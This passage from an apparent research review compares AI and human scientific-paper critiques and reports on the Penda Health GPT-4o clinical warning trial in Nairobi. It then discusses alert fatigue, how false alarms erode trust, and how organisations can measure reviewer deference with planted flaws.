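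| Reviewer | Correct | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI agents made more false criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. The limit of five criticisms may have helped by making the agents choose their strongest points, while human reviewers could also list minor ones. Only GPT-5.2's advantage over the best human in fully positive criticisms was statistically reliable.

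About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. However, the three AI agents repeated one another far more than people did. Two criticisms from different agents made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. An editor who adds a second and third AI review therefore has to read a good deal of repetition to get each new point.

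The scientists' comments show why a detailed criticism can still waste time. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models. It quoted the paper, explained the bias and described the likely effect on the results. But the paper did correct the bias, with an equation and several lines of explanation elsewhere in the text. The scientists complained 37 times that the AI had described something as missing when the paper contained it.

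Evidence is a weaker safeguard against this type of false alarm, because a quotation can show that a passage contains an error but not that the rest of the paper lacks a correction. To verify that there is no correction, the reviewer has to search the whole paper. A critic could reduce that work by listing the sections it checked and the search terms it used, which would also make a careless search easier to spot.

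The most common complaint, with 54 mentions, was that the AI did not know what a field treats as normal. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the information was missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because the laboratory CERN keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to release it. The reviewer had to know the field to spot this mistake, because no check of the paper would have exposed it.

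The scientists spent 469 hours judging the criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism, including the time to read the paper and answer other questions. Many journal editors and programmers could not spend that long on every point. The study shows how good the criticisms were when experts had time to check them, but not what busy people would have done with them.

### Graded warnings in Nairobi clinics

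Penda Health tested AI warnings during ordinary patient visits at its clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits. About half of the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random, had AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check their notes, diagnoses and treatments as they typed. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

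The tool graded its responses by severity. Green meant no concern and appeared as a tick. Yellow meant moderate concern and appeared as a bell that the clinician could ignore. Red meant serious concern, and the clinician had to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing. The model also gave a reason and suggested an action, so a red response was a short critique as well as a warning.

Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because the physicians judged each visit from the clinician's notes and the tool encouraged longer ones. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they still felt unwell eight days later.

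The visits also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits. That is very roughly 48 minutes of clinicians' time per treatment error prevented, though the tool also prevented other kinds of error in that time.

### Whether the clinicians grew tired of the warnings

Of these studies, the Penda study comes closest to measuring fatigue, because it followed the same clinicians for 11 weeks. Its main indicator was the share of visits that ended with a red response still in place. The tool also ran for clinicians who could not see it, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have received.

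At first, 35–40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so the warnings were having almost no effect. Penda might not have noticed this without the silent comparison, because a warning can disappear unread when the clinician adds more information to the record. Some clinicians were ignoring the warnings, but others may not have seen them in time because the system was slow and pop-ups did not always appear.

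Penda's engineers made the tool faster, and its managers began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending in red then fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others. On average, clinicians responded more to the warnings over time, whereas fatigue would have made them respond less. In a survey, every respondent who had the tool said it improved care, but clinicians still complained of alert fatigue, so people can evidently complain about warnings even while responding to them more.

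Despite the encouraging average, the rate got worse towards the end of the study among the tenth of clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians were generally disengaged. The study can't separate the effects of coaching and faster software, and an organisation that installed a similar tool without either might see a different trend.

The share of visits with a red first response also fell from 45% to 35% for clinicians with the tool, and barely changed for those without it. Clinicians with the tool may have learned to avoid common mistakes, as the researchers believe, or learned which details to write down to prevent a red response. Both probably happened to some degree, since the physicians also found fewer errors.

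Getting the severity levels right took repeated testing. In early versions, the tool gave red responses whenever parts of a patient's history were missing. The requests for this information were reasonable, but following all of them would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. In another early version, acknowledging one red pop-up could trigger the next, even if the clinician was still typing.

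The physicians who rated the visits found treatment errors in 68% of those that ended in red, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. The error rate fell from red to green, as it should, but a clinician who took a green tick as approval would still have been wrong a third of the time. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so the colour gave clinicians almost no information about those errors. The physicians often disagreed about whether the same visit contained an error, so these percentages are rough.

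### How false alarms could become more costly over time

False alarms could do lasting damage in three ways. Reviewers could trust the critic less and reject real points they would once have accepted. They could dismiss points before looking at the evidence. Or they could spend so much effort responding to its critiques that they stop searching for flaws the critiques don't cover.

A reporting rule that weighs each point separately doesn't account for how false alarms can lower reviewers' trust in the other points. Suppose a critic makes 50 points, 40 of them real, and reviewers accept 90% of the real ones, so they catch 36 flaws. The designer then lowers the threshold for reporting, which adds 100 points, 10 of them real. If reviewers still accepted 90% of the real points, they would catch 45 flaws. But if the false alarms pushed that rate below 72%, they would catch fewer than 36, after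 reading three times as many points.

Reviewers can lose trust in a critic without being fatigued. If nine out of ten of its points are false, a reviewer who has learned to dismiss them quickly may be using their time well. This becomes a problem when the reviewer dismisses a point backed by a failing test as quickly as one with no evidence. Critics that attach strong evidence only to their best points could help reviewers recognize those points, but none of the field studies tested this.

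The evidence for all three mechanisms is indirect. The low response of experienced programmers to AI comments is consistent with lower trust, and the smaller share of feedback taken up from long lists at ICLR is consistent with faster dismissal. The single human comments in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* are consistent with less independent search. Each pattern also has a harmless explanation, so an organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are tiring has to measure it.

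### Signs to monitor

Four measurements cover most of what could go wrong. Each is easy to misread alone, so the table pairs it with a comparison.

| Sign | What a change may mean | Compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal rate | A rise may mean less trust or a worse critic; a fall may mean a better critic or less checking | Experts' judgments of a sample of accepted and dismissed points |
| Time per point | A fall may mean practice or careless checking | Accuracy on planted points in the same weeks |
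| Missed planted flaws that the critic did not mention | A rise suggests less independent search | The same reviewers' results on work without a critique |
| Acceptance of planted false alarms | A rise suggests more deference | Acceptance of real points of similar difficulty |

Suppose the time reviewers spend per point falls from six minutes to three. If they still reject the planted false alarms and accept the real points, they have probably become more skilled. If they accept more of both, they are approving points without checking them. If they reject more of both, they have started to ignore the critic, and the first step is to find out which kinds of point are usually false.

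Small teams will need a long time to detect a change. Suppose reviewers accept 10% of planted false alarms and the team wants a good chance of noticing a rise to 20%. It would need about 200 planted false alarms before the change and 200 after it, according to the formula used for planning trials. Twenty reviewers who each see one a week would take ten weeks to produce each set. The team should also look at individual reviewers, as Penda did, because a few people who have stopped reading may not noticeably change the average.

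A team can copy Penda's silent comparison by recording critiques of a random sample of ordinary work without showing them to the reviewers. If reviewers fix the same flaws as often without seeing the critiques, a low dismissal rate is little evidence that the critiques help. For high-risk work, someone else should read the hidden critiques soon enough to act on a serious finding.

The organisation should tell reviewers that it plants some flaws and false alarms, but not which ones. A system must remove every planted flaw before anyone uses the work. In a clinic, a planted false alarm could harm a patient, so these tests belong in training cases, not live visits.
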